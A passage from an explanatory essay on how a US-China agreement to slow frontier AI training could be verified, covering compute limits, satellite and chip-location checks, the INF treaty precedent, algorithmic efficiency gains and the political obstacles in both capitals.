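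Washington and Beijing made a start during a Chinese state visit in September, when the White House took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline doesn't limit AI development, but if the two governments reached an agreement, they would need a quick way to ask each other about suspected cheating.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said his government would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and accidents, and independent checks. The US and China, both G20 members, might sign it fairly readily because, as Burnham describes it, it wouldn't cap how capable AI can become. Without a cap, though, it would also do less to slow AI development.

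### What inspectors could check

To limit AI development, governments would first have to choose something they could measure. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so the obvious choice is the amount of compute used in a training run. Suppose they banned any run larger than Grok 4's, though an actual limit would probably be higher.

They would then look for data centers big enough to break the limit. A developer in a hurry could break it in ten weeks with 200,000 H200s. Including servers and cooling, each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, so the site would use 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a site like that, along with its power lines and cooling equipment, long before it is finished.

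A cheater who spreads the same run over a whole year is much harder to catch, because it then needs only 40,000 chips and 60 megawatts. Ten sites could share the work and use 6 megawatts each, about as much as an ordinary data center. Training across distant sites is slower and more difficult, but it can be done.

So inspectors would also need an accurate count of chips. The 40,000 chips are less than 7% of the H200s reportedly in Hong Kong in November. An error of a few percent in a count of China's chips could hide a forbidden run.

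Finally, inspectors would need to know what the declared chips were being used for. Traditional training uses thousands of connected chips for weeks, while answering customers' questions takes only small groups of chips. Inspectors could therefore detect training by measuring the traffic between groups, or prevent it by restricting the cables that connect them. These methods work less well for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time writing answers, as it does when serving customers.

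The table gives rough guesses at how long detection would take.

| What inspectors check | How they check it | How a government could cheat | Time to detect cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of chips | Staff at the advanced factories | Build a secret factory | Months, probably before it opens |
| Location of chips | Serial numbers and signals from the chips | Smuggle chips or hide old ones | Days if chips report regularly, otherwise until the next count |
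| Large data centers | Satellites and electricity records | Use many small sites | Months for a large site, perhaps never for small ones |
| Use of declared chips | Permanent meters, or visits | Disguise training as ordinary use | Days with good meters, perhaps years with occasional visits |
| Use of a new model for AI research | Evaluators who can read a company's records | Run an unrecorded copy | Unknown |

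The last row is a problem for Amodei's waiting period. Satellites can't detect whether engineers are using a new model to design the next one. Evaluators with the same access as employees might find out, but it is hard to imagine China giving Americans that access at DeepSeek, or the US giving it to Chinese evaluators at OpenAI. The wait would work better as an American law than as a treaty with China, at least at first.

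### How missile inspections worked

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. They had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each side could make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, starting at 20 a year. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile factories.

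Occasional visits would be much less useful for AI than for missiles. If China declared 100 data centers and inspectors visited 20 a year at random, they would have about a 4% chance of visiting a particular one during a ten-week training run. The INF Treaty also gave the host country nine hours to get inspectors to a site after they named it. A missile base is hard to hide in nine hours, but engineers can stop a training run in seconds and spend the rest of the time deleting the evidence.

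The inspectors at the factory gate are a better precedent. Keeping 30 inspectors at each of 100 data centers would take 3,000 people, which would cost little compared with the data centers themselves. Permanent meters would reduce that number if both sides trusted them.

The INF Treaty also shows what can happen without inspectors. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. American officials later said Russia had begun flight tests of a forbidden missile in the late 2000s. The US didn't publicly accuse Russia of breaking the treaty until 2014, and withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement couldn't survive a delay of several years, because the cheater might be several generations of models ahead by then.

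Missiles were in one respect easier to control than AI chips, because neither country needed them to run its hospitals or banks. Governments that limit AI training will want to keep most of the same chips available for other uses.

### Why inspectors need the chip suppliers

A few companies could tell inspectors where most of the world's advanced chips came from. TSMC knows how many processors it makes for Nvidia, and Nvidia knows who first bought them. ASML knows which factories have its most advanced machines. Without their records, inspectors would have to search for chips that had already passed through several resellers.

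Chip designers can also make chips that help prove where they are. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km in a millisecond. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 km from Singapore, so a signal from a computer in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shanghai and return. A chip that answers in 2 milliseconds must be within 200 km of the computer. A check like this could have shown whether the chips sold to Megaspeed had stayed in Singapore.

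The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to be able to confirm their location before companies could export them. Amodei supports it and two other export-control bills, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors. A location check doesn't need either, but Chinese regulators had already summoned the company over suspected security risks in the H20. Beijing probably wouldn't accept chips that report to an American company unless its own engineers could examine how they worked.

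Nvidia has mixed incentives. Tracking chips could cost it sales to buyers who plan to pass them on. But an agreement that let China buy monitored chips would bring Nvidia customers and give inspectors a reliable count of those chips.

Huang's case for selling chips to China is stronger on verifying a slowdown agreement than on national security. Western suppliers can't count the chips Huawei makes, so the more China relies on Huawei, the more any agreement depends on Beijing letting inspectors into Chinese factories. But the sales would still reduce the American lead.

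### Cheating and better algorithms

The harm from a secret violation depends on how long it lasts, though opponents of an agreement often assume that a single violation would lose the race. Suppose the US leads China by seven months and both agree to halve their speed, but China secretly continues at full speed. If the US finds out after three months and speeds up again, its lead will have shrunk by a month and a half, to five and a half months.

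Inspectors therefore have some time to catch a violation, as long as they catch it well before the lead is gone and the US is ready to speed up when they do. If AI is already improving itself quickly, even a month and a half might be decisive, which is a reason to negotiate early.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continues, a secret year-long run becomes much easier to hide:

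| Years after the agreement | Chips needed to reach the same capability | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 60 megawatts |
| 1 | 14,000 | 21 megawatts |
| 2 | 5,000 | 8 megawatts |
| 3 | 1,800 | 3 megawatts |

Governments could lower the limit each year, but after a few years they would be inspecting ordinary companies and universities. A limit on compute can therefore delay a dangerous capability by a few years but can't prevent it forever. Restricting large experiments might also slow the search for better algorithms, though researchers could save up their ideas and use them when the agreement ended.

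Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help inspectors by monitoring arms control agreements. Each government would then have to trust that AI.

### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration doesn't want even the domestic version of this plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's November proposals. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they would need two thirds of both houses to override a Trump veto. States may be able to act sooner. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

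Trump's resistance does not rule out every agreement with China. He dislikes regulation at home but was still willing to work on a hotline with Beijing, and he might like a deal that let him claim to have restrained China. He would find inspections harder to accept, because they would apply to American data centers too.

Beijing would have its own objections. It would have little reason to agree to freeze both countries' training runs at their present size, because the US would keep its advantage in compute. Setting the same limit for both countries might suit China very well. If Chinese runs are still much smaller than American ones, a limit at Grok 4's level would stop American runs from growing while Chinese ones caught up. The two governments would have to agree on something in between.

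Amodei also wants to negotiate with China while "holding the line on export controls". Chinese officials may think the US is asking them to give up a race it is trying to make them lose. The US could offer monitored chips in exchange for inspections, but that would give up part of what Amodei hopes will protect the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put more weight on giving rivals reasons to cooperate, perhaps together with carefully designed deterrence. Deterrence doesn't require China's agreement, but threatening a Chinese AI project could lead to the war they want to avoid.

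### Critics who think pacing is too weak

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, supports much of Amodei's plan and agrees that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", and he thinks Amodei asserts but doesn't really argue that careful companies can make the risk very small. Waiting 90 days between models only postpones the disaster if nobody knows how to control superintelligence.

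Amodei's fifth principle is a partial answer. A law that blocks more capable models until safety catches up would become a pause if safety never caught up. Its effect would depend largely on who decides, and on whether companies must prove a model is safe or the government must prove it is dangerous. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes letting a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments decide the pace.

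Others want a ban. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That is close to Amodei's speed limit, which would make a company wait 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but Casar's ban would never allow it.

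A ban on all large training runs would in some ways be easier to verify than pacing, because any large run that inspectors found would break the rules. Under pacing, they would also have to decide whether the run was permitted. But a ban that covered only American companies would let China catch up, so supporters of a ban need an agreement with Beijing even more than Amodei does.
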